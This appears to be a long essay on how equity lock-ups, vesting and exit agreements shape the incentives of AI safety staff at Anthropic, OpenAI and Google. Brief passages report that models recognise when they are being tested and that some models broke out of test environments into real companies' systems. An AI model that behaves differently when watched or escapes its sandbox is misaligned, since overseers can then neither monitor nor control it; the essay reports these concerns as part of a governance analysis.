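Anthropic had considered a lock-up longer than the customary 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It settled on a staggered one. Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to about 315 million shares as soon as trading began. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that these sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. MarketWatch's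 *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable, which covers other shareholders as well as staff. About 303 million shares become available on each of 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion become available on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its annual results. More are released after each set of quarterly results until every share is free.

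In the first few days of trading, the shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 to $88.30 at that Friday's close. An employee with 100,000 vested shares, under a lock-up that let her sell only a tenth of them, would have received $1.115 million by selling those at the opening price. Her other 90,000 shares would have lost about $2.1 million in value by Friday, before she could sell any of them.

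Staggering the share releases has an advantage for safety decisions. If all of an officer's shares became available on one day in May, she would have a strong reason to dislike a launch delay in April. With eight or ten release dates, less of her wealth depends on the price at any one of them. But another share release will nearly always be coming soon. A launch decision in January 2027, for example, would fall within about two weeks of a share release.

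Vesting continues after a listing. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for companies preparing to list, states that staff can sell shares from employee plans on the public market only subject to vesting restrictions and any lock-up agreement. So even after Anthropic's last lock-up ends, a safety officer with $4 million in unvested equity will lose it if the company dismisses her. Employees also receive Class E shares, which Anthropic created for them at the listing. These carry votes on a few matters but have no economic value, so they don't increase what an officer could lose.

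Having money they can spend might also lead some staff to leave. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised that possibility on the day trading began. Financial independence could help safety officers stay and object to launches, because they could afford to lose their jobs. But if the most financially independent officers leave, launch decisions will fall to newer colleagues with more unvested equity.

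### Would preset selling plans help?

In July 2026, Anthropic was considering requiring all its employees to sell their shares through preset plans to avoid insider trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*, which reported no decision. Under these plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the US rule that permits them, employees commit in advance to the dates, amounts and prices of their sales. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use them. Most employees of listed companies sell during windows that open after quarterly results.

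The insider-trading problem is acute for safety officers. An officer who knows that a major launch is about to slip can't lawfully sell her shares until the public learns of it, because the news would move the share price. If her sales were already scheduled, she would not have to break the law to protect her savings. She also couldn't approve a launch in order to sell at a good price the following week, because she would have set the sale date months earlier.

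But a plan doesn't make her indifferent to the price. Suppose Petra has 20,000 shares to sell at $250 each, and a delayed launch would lower the price by 3% for three months. If she must sell everything in a single tender offer during those months, the delay costs her $150,000. If a preset plan sells 1,000 shares a month for 20 months, only three sales happen at the lower price, and she loses $22,500. If she can sell whenever she likes, she waits for the price to recover and loses nothing.

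So if the price falls temporarily, a preset plan is much better for Petra than one big sale, but worse than complete freedom to choose when she sells. If the price never recovers, she loses the same $150,000 under all three arrangements, as long as she sells after the fall. A plan with a minimum price could be worse still. If her plan sells only above $245, a 3% fall to $242.50 stops her sales, which gives her a new reason to worry about small falls.

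The main benefit would come from regular sales that the company can't cancel, which would steadily reduce Petra's stake and give her manager no say over whether she gets paid for her shares. A safety officer's plan should therefore sell fixed amounts on fixed dates, with no minimum price. Petra would have to set it up when she had no inside information, which could be difficult for someone who spends most of the year testing unreleased models. The plan could sell only vested shares, so it wouldn't reduce her expected loss from dismissal.

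### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company. He told Axios that employees had to stay for six months before any stock vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. His first shares would have vested in about early November, shortly before the company listed.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He faced the same kind of vesting schedule as a safety officer, although his job did not involve judging whether models were safe to release. He announced his resignation in a post on X that received more than 115 million views. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

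He criticised both of his employers. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but had joined a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quoted his conclusion that "neither company is acting responsibly".

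Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he did not accuse it of suppressing a safety finding. He feared that pressure to race would later force the company to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead. He was also concerned that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

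Giving up the shares made Coxon's warning more believable. People often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and an employee with shares would profit if that worked. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

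He still held equity in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest, since a scandal at Anthropic could in principle help its rival. That is a weak explanation for his post, though, because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. The equity may have mattered more as a financial cushion. Someone with valuable shares from a previous job can better afford to forfeit new ones, even if he has to wait for his former employer to arrange a sale.

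His resignation shows that unvested equity does not always keep people in place, but not how often it does. An employee who shared his fears but decided to wait two more months for her shares to vest would have left no public record of that decision, and by November she would have had another instalment to wait for.

### The colleagues who stayed

Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research (on making models pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

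Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the most senior employees are the most worried. He wrote that the developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems.

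These statements count against the view that unsold equity silences people. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares, and by September 2026 employees were weeks away from being able to sell them on a public market for the first time. If money on that scale reliably kept people quiet, the effect should have been strongest then. Hubinger and Marks were not alone in speaking out. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

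This is limited evidence, because warning that AI in general could be catastrophic is much easier than telling your employer that next week's model is unsafe. The warning fits what Anthropic's leaders have argued for years, so an employee who repeats it is unlikely to be fired. Signing the July letter was easier than refusing to approve a launch, because the letter did not ask any company to slow down alone. A safety officer who blocks a model may also have to act alone, without the protection that the 1,300 signatories gave one another.

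Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is harder to explain away. He made a specific criticism, in his own field, about his employer's central safety problem, about seven weeks before Anthropic publicly filed to sell its shares.

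## Exit agreements and the freedom to criticise

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he gave up only shares that had not yet vested. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret.

Nondisparagement clauses are common in the United States. Shen (2024), in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, describes them as a standard part of separation agreements. The company usually offers severance pay in return, and an employee who would rather be free to criticise it can turn the money down. If Petra's company dismissed her and offered three months' salary for signing such a clause, she would be deciding whether to accept an extra $100,000. OpenAI offered departing employees no extra money. Under its terms, Petra would have been deciding after two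 years whether to keep $5 million she had already earned.

### How OpenAI's exit documents fitted together

The news site Vox published the documents in May 2024. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled them to a share of future profits, and held the units through companies called Aestas. Under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. Otherwise the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any payments received on those units since leaving.

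A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so an employee who read this clause on joining would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI free to add other terms. The agreement protected a few of the departing employee's rights, such as the right to sue over later events, but not the right to speak.

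OpenAI added the ban on criticism in the release itself. Departing employees who signed the 2024 version promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation (OpenAI, 2024). The promise also covered its officers, directors and investors, and had no end date and no exception for true criticism.

Leavers also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell only their immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser, and were liable if any of those people told someone else. If OpenAI proved that a leaver had broken the agreement, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs. Most disputes would go to private arbitration instead of open court.

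OpenAI's covering letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

These terms would have been much weaker separately. Few people would have accepted a lifelong ban on criticism if they had nothing to lose by refusing. Without the power to take units back later, OpenAI would have lost its leverage over people once they had signed. If they had been free to discuss the terms, they could have warned new recruits, who might have negotiated before joining. The secrecy depended on nearly everyone signing, because anyone who refused had not promised to keep the release secret. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the cancellation provision dated from 2019, about five years before the public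 heard of it.

OpenAI had other ways to pressure someone who refused to sign. Under the Aestas agreement, it could at any time buy out a former employee's units at fair market value. It could also decide who took part in tender offers, and it told one person who refused to sign that he would be excluded from them.

### Why the threat worked without being carried out

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. That doesn't show how much pressure people felt, because OpenAI would have had no reason to carry out the threat if everyone signed. Suppose a departing employee with $1.7 million in units saw only a one-in-ten chance of losing the units by refusing to sign. Refusing would still mean an expected loss of $170,000, in exchange for a freedom to criticise that many people never plan to use.

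OpenAI may well have been bluffing when it threatened to cancel departing employees' units, since doing so could have led to a lawsuit and exposed the arrangement. But employees had a week to decide, and the former colleagues who might have known whether the threat was real were forbidden to discuss the terms.

The agreements also weakened safety officers still at the company. An officer who can resign and publicly explain why has some influence over managers who want to avoid publicity. Resigning after two years would already cost Petra her unvested shares. On OpenAI's terms, explaining her reasons would also have put her $5 million in vested shares at risk, so her managers could have worried less about losing her.

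Outsiders lost information too. They could not safely infer that someone who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 had no serious complaint, because that person may have kept quiet to protect their savings.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and refused to sign the exit papers. He told The New York Times for a June 2024 story that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME put it at about $2 million.

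After simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him, Kokotajlo estimated on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, they would have had at most $300,000 left without it.

He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in the future, but wasn't sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". That made refusing a hard choice, because he risked a large, immediate loss for a vague benefit that would go mostly to other people. Another commenter asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the equity and giving it away. The answer depends on what he would go on to say, which nobody could have known in April.

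By June he had used that freedom to tell The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI and that its safety procedures, including a review board it ran jointly with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. If Kokotajlo had signed the release, he could have lost his units for saying this, even if it was true. In the end he kept his equity, because OpenAI promised in May not to cancel vested units even if the holder had refused to sign.

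### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first told Vox, in a statement Futurism quoted, that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Altman repeated this on 18 May in a post on X: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have.

The signatures on the documents complicated this account. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement as chief executive in April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed an exit letter stating that the departing employee had to sign a release to keep vested units. The general release named Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as its signatory.

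Altman's signature proves that he approved a document containing the cancellation clause, but not that he had read the clause. Chief executives sign many long contracts, and this clause did not mention criticism. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because his letter was short and stated the condition plainly. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, and he took the blame for their failure to notice it sooner.

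Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, submitted the declaration with a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge declined to accept the brief, so the court did not test the accusation.

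On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their nondisparagement agreements. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not a person had signed the agreement, and it removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers. In June, it promised to stop forcing former staff to sell their units back at fair market value, according to an internal document that Newsio (2024) quoted.

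OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. People usually negotiate these individually, and senior staff are in the best position to do so. The exception may therefore have covered few people, but some of the best informed. OpenAI could have released them and still kept its promise not to criticise them.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

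Anthropic had used nondisparagement clauses too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had concluded that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June.

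Someone who refused to sign had much less to lose than at OpenAI, because they gave up severance pay but kept all their vested shares. But companies usually pay severance to people they have asked to leave, and these might include a safety officer who had fallen out with management. That officer may well have something to criticise, and needs the money more than someone leaving for a better job.

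McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this a lie, saying that the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to reveal the clause. In a follow-up comment, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had used confidential agreements. He said that people could now discuss them despite any earlier secrecy terms, although the company would keep its own obligations under mutual agreements. Habryka's objection was fair, because people who had clearly promised secrecy needed to be released from that promise rather than have it clarified.

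Someone who is allowed to mention a clause may still not be allowed to criticise the company. Anthropic also addressed this, promising not to enforce old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. People with other complaints, such as how the company treated its staff, had less protection.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and a group of other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several of OpenAI's current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

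1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff can also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
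4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the letter's first request when it changed its exit papers in May. It told The New York Times that it also had an anonymous hotline, but an internal hotline falls short of the second request because the letter asked for a way to reach people outside the company.

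The fourth request is much harder for a company to accept. It would let an employee decide that internal channels had failed and then publish information protected by contract. An employee could easily misjudge whether those channels had failed, or leak something dangerous in good faith. But without any such exception to confidentiality, a company that ignores a warning can also stop the public from hearing the evidence for it.

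### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2024. In a letter of 1 July, they urged the agency to act against agreements that discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quoted Senator Chuck Grassley as saying that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers.

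The 2024 release expressly allowed people to give information to any state or federal agency, but it made them give up any money they might receive as a result. This waiver matters because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, partly to make up for the damage that reporting can do to a career.

SEC rules prohibit impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations, and the agency applies them to private companies too. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI's waiver looks similar, which gave the complaint a sound legal basis, though a fine that size would have had little effect on a company worth more than $80 billion.

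The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new agreements.

### What US law already voids

US law makes several parts of these agreements unenforceable. A company can't use a contract to stop someone reporting a crime or a securities violation to the authorities. Under federal labour law, it generally can't stop ordinary employees from discussing their working conditions with one another. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that employers break this law merely by offering severance agreements with broad nondisparagement and secrecy terms. A later board can reverse that ruling,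 and the law does not protect supervisors, who probably include any safety officer in charge of a team.

California, whose law governed OpenAI's release, forbids employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful conduct at work. It also requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI gave them seven days, which would usually have been enough. Federal law requires employers to give workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age discrimination claims, so OpenAI's release of those claims would probably not have bound them.

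The whole agreement was also open to challenge, because a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI gave people units they had already earned. Staff had accepted a general release when they joined, which the company could have cited in reply, but a general release is normally a promise not to sue. A court might well have rejected the ban on criticism for that reason, although OpenAI withdrew the ban before any court had to decide.

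These rules do little for a safety officer who thinks a lawful launch is reckless. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the "Right to Warn" group without charge, told The New York Times that traditional whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, but many AI risks don't involve breaking the law. Newer statutes, such as California's SB 53, also cover some reports of serious danger.

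Even a clause that a court would throw out can keep people quiet. Suppose Petra has signed a release like OpenAI's and left with $5 million in vested shares. A lawyer tells her that she has a 90% chance of winning if the company tries to take the shares back. If she criticises the company and it does try, her expected loss is $500,000. Under OpenAI's terms, the loser would also pay the winner's legal costs. Most people in her position would keep quiet, and the company would never have to defend the clause in court.

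Many people never ask a lawyer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal reported meeting many people so uncomfortable with the legal ambiguity that they shared almost nothing about their former employers. Secret terms made this worse because nobody else could check what a person had agreed to.

### Why companies need confidentiality

By refusing to sign the release, Kokotajlo avoided a nondisparagement clause, which would have restricted the opinions he could express about OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined the company, which restricted the information he could disclose.

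AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a model was trained, and a criminal could exploit the details of a security flaw or a failed safeguard. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported that companies increasingly sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other forms of intellectual property protect AI technology poorly. Outsiders also routinely sign confidentiality agreements. Another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion had signed OpenAI's at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk.

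Suppose Petra leaves after the test in which her model's safeguards stopped 97 of 100 attacks. If she tells a journalist that the company launches models too quickly, she breaks a nondisparagement clause but reveals no secrets. If she publishes instructions for the three successful attacks, she breaks her confidentiality agreement, and the company is right to object, because criminals could copy the attacks.

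A difficult case is that Petra might want to reveal that three attacks in 100 got through and that the company launched anyway. This would help the public judge her warning and would be of little use to an attacker, but it would probably breach an agreement as broad as OpenAI's 2024 release, in which proprietary information included "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices". If the company removed only the nondisparagement clause, Petra could say that she was worried but could not give much of the evidence. The "Right to Warn" group made this complaint about broad confidentiality agreements.

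A narrower agreement could protect training methods, security details and instructions for causing harm, while letting former staff reveal overall test results and whether the company followed its own safety policy. Some results would still be sensitive, since even a failure rate can help attackers find weaknesses. But the company could list those results in advance instead of treating everything about its work as secret.

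### Exit terms in 2026

OpenAI says its standard exit papers have not included a nondisparagement clause since May 2024. David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* supports this, as does Coxon's criticism of OpenAI, which would have put his equity in the company at risk under the earlier terms.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, credits Anthropic for renouncing the clauses in severance agreements. Outsiders know less about how the companies handle concerns internally. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI said theirs were not public. The Information has since reported that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps.

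As of November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind's London office were pressing Google to remove contract clauses that restricted criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new recruits. The researchers wanted it to change the older contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described the growing frustration in London. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) said the central issue was whether researchers could explain potential harms without fear of consequences from the company.

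Google's assurance has some value, especially now that it is public. But employees with older contracts have to trust future managers to honour it, and those employees include the longest-serving staff, who probably know most about how the company makes safety decisions. If Google does not intend to use the clauses, it would lose very little by releasing these employees from them in writing, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff in 2024.

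## Reporting to the chief executive and the superalignment departures of 2024

Exit terms matter most to people who are leaving, but a safety officer who stays depends every day on the managers in her reporting line. They decide how much computing power she gets, whom she can hire and when her results are due, and they judge her performance. Through these decisions, managers can weaken a safety team without rejecting any of its findings or even intending to weaken it.

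### What managers control

Testing a model requires running it, which takes computing power. Suppose one of the safeguards Petra tests fails against 3% of attacks. If she has enough computing power to try 100 attacks, she has only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If her manager cuts her computing budget by four-fifths, she can try 20, and that chance rises to 54%. Her report will be accurate, and nobody will have altered it. An expert would notice that 20 attacks prove little, but an executive reading a one-page summary might not.

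Deadlines and hiring have similar effects. If the full set of tests takes three weeks and the launch is ten days away, Petra has to drop some of them. If she has also lost the colleague who could tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and can't hire a replacement, she will probably drop that check.

Her manager also rates her performance, and the rating affects her bonus, chances of promotion and next share grant. If the company rates people partly on the launches they helped deliver, Petra would get a lower rating in a year when she delayed one, even if her manager agreed with her finding.

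The company can also move her to other work. She would keep her salary, her shares would keep vesting, and the company might have a good business reason for the move. But if nobody still on the team understands why those three successful attacks worried her, nobody there will pursue the concern after she moves.

Finally, managers influence what the board hears. Petra might write that she has low confidence in the safeguards. Her manager's summary might mention "some open questions", and the chief executive might tell the directors that testing is nearly complete. Both could defend their wording. Petra could correct the directors' impression only by speaking to them without her managers in the room.

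All of these decisions can have innocent explanations, because chips and experienced staff are scarce and every team wants more than it gets. Outsiders need a benchmark to judge whether a company is depriving its safety team of resources. OpenAI provided one in 2023, when it promised a specific share of its computing power to safety research.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over the following four years it would devote to this work 20% of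 the computing power it had obtained so far.

That promise was less precise than it sounded. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team told Fortune that its members never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI also promised the computing power to work on the problem, not just to the team, since it expected many teams to contribute. Because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company acquired more chips. If capacity tripled, 20% of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one.

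Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the company's regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

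According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The team lasted a little over ten months, so at 5% a year it would have been due about 4%. If both percentages refer to the same total, it received at most half of that. But if The New Yorker's figure refers to a total that had tripled since July 2023, the team received the equivalent of 3% to 6% of the original total, and OpenAI could argue that it was roughly on schedule.

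That interpretation is generous, and it is hard to reconcile with six people saying that the team got far less than it was promised. To settle the matter, outsiders would need OpenAI's own figures and would need to know how often other research teams' requests were refused, because a high refusal rate means little if every team faced the same one. Whichever figure is right, the team was clearly in a weak position, because its leaders could not enforce the promise and had to ask for computing power from executives who also needed it for products.

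### After the board fired Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a director, voted to fire Altman and told him the news. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he and several other directors left the board.

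Sutskever remained an employee, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and had no further role in directing the team. They said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Five sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse. Another disagreed, saying the team had faced the same problems from the beginning. If that source is right, the executives were not simply punishing the team for Sutskever's vote.

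Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many may have supported him out of loyalty, or because they thought the directors had handled the firing badly. The board had not cited a safety finding, so the episode did not directly test whether directors could block a dangerous launch. But directors who back a safety officer against a chief executive may face a similar revolt from employees whose savings depend on the chief executive winning.

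### Why Sutskever and Leike left

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May. Leike wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about priorities and had finally "reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and found it increasingly hard to get crucial research done. OpenAI disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

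Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe, and wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work closely with the people building a model can find its faults earlier, and theories about systems that don't exist yet are hard to check. But Altman and Brockman defended a change of strategy without explaining why the company had refused computing power to a team it was still advertising as vital.

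Leike said he resigned because requests for resources had been refused and because he disagreed with the leadership over priorities. That disagreement was a matter of trust in the leadership, as was Daniel Kokotajlo's reason for resigning a month earlier.

Money affected what the public learned. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Leike posted his criticism a day before Altman publicly promised that vested equity was safe, when people who spoke out could still lose theirs under OpenAI's exit terms. His account is more credible because he had a financial reason to leave quietly.

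Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but the exit terms gave anyone leaving then a good reason to write something similar. His post is therefore weak evidence about what he thought of the company's safety work.

### What departures can prove

By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left, according to Kokotajlo's estimate in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. The 14 or so who had gone included John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" and not acting together. With an ordinary staff turnover of, say, 15% a year, a group that size would lose four or five people in a year.

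Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the natural inference from the end of the superalignment team, that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The departures support that view, especially since Leike gave a similar reason. But we might also expect them if OpenAI's leaders cared about catastrophic risk and had lost faith in this team's approach, or if the fight over Altman had made it impossible for Sutskever to work with them. Murati and McGrew, who were not safety staff and had been involved in refusing the team's requests, also announced their departures that September.

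It is even harder to tell from departures how strongly money and career worries keep people from leaving. Suppose 14 of the 30 safety staff had lost trust in OpenAI, and all 14 left because they had no such worries. Or suppose 28 had lost trust, but half of them stayed because of their shares or careers. In both cases, outsiders would see 14 people leave and 16 stay. But in the second case, 14 of the 16 who stayed had lost trust and kept quiet, while in the first, none had lost trust.

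Some people left despite their equity and career ties to the company, but their departures don't show how many others stayed because of those ties. Some researchers stay because they agree with the company. Others may have doubts but think they can do more good from the inside. Kokotajlo had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some members of the old team had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

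Kokotajlo also thought incentives shaped what people at AI companies sincerely believed. Employees conclude that it would be good for humanity if their company won the race to AGI, he told Goldman, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". That could be true of many of them, but critics of AI safety say something similar about researchers whose funding depends on the risk being serious. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the danger to humanity overhyped without the incentive of OpenAI shares.

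If unsold and unvested shares keep people in their jobs, resignations should cluster just after vesting dates and tender offers. AI companies have the records to check this and could publish the result without naming anyone. They could also use these records to check whether people with large unvested stakes resign less often than colleagues in similar jobs with small ones.

Current staff could be surveyed anonymously about whether they had ever withheld a safety concern, and why. This would help to identify silence but not bias. To look for bias, a company could give the same test results to its own safety officers and to equally skilled people with no stake in the company, then compare their judgements.

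The departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2024 don't show whether the threat to vested equity had been keeping people in place. If it had, more of them should have left after the company withdrew the threat by changing its exit terms in May, and several of the people Kokotajlo named did leave that summer. But OpenAI had disbanded the superalignment team only days before the change, and nobody can tell which event prompted them to go.

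Some of those who stayed have also spoken out. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the AGI readiness team he had led. The team had worked on policies to help both the company and society, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage's explanation was friendlier than Leike's. He wrote that he wanted to publish more freely, and that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He also accepted that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest.

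Managers can also control what researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. A company has to review papers for trade secrets and dangerous details. But if the review also considers whether a paper will embarrass the company, safety researchers may stop writing such papers.

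OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, changed heads repeatedly. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to recruiting by the summer of 2025. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026.

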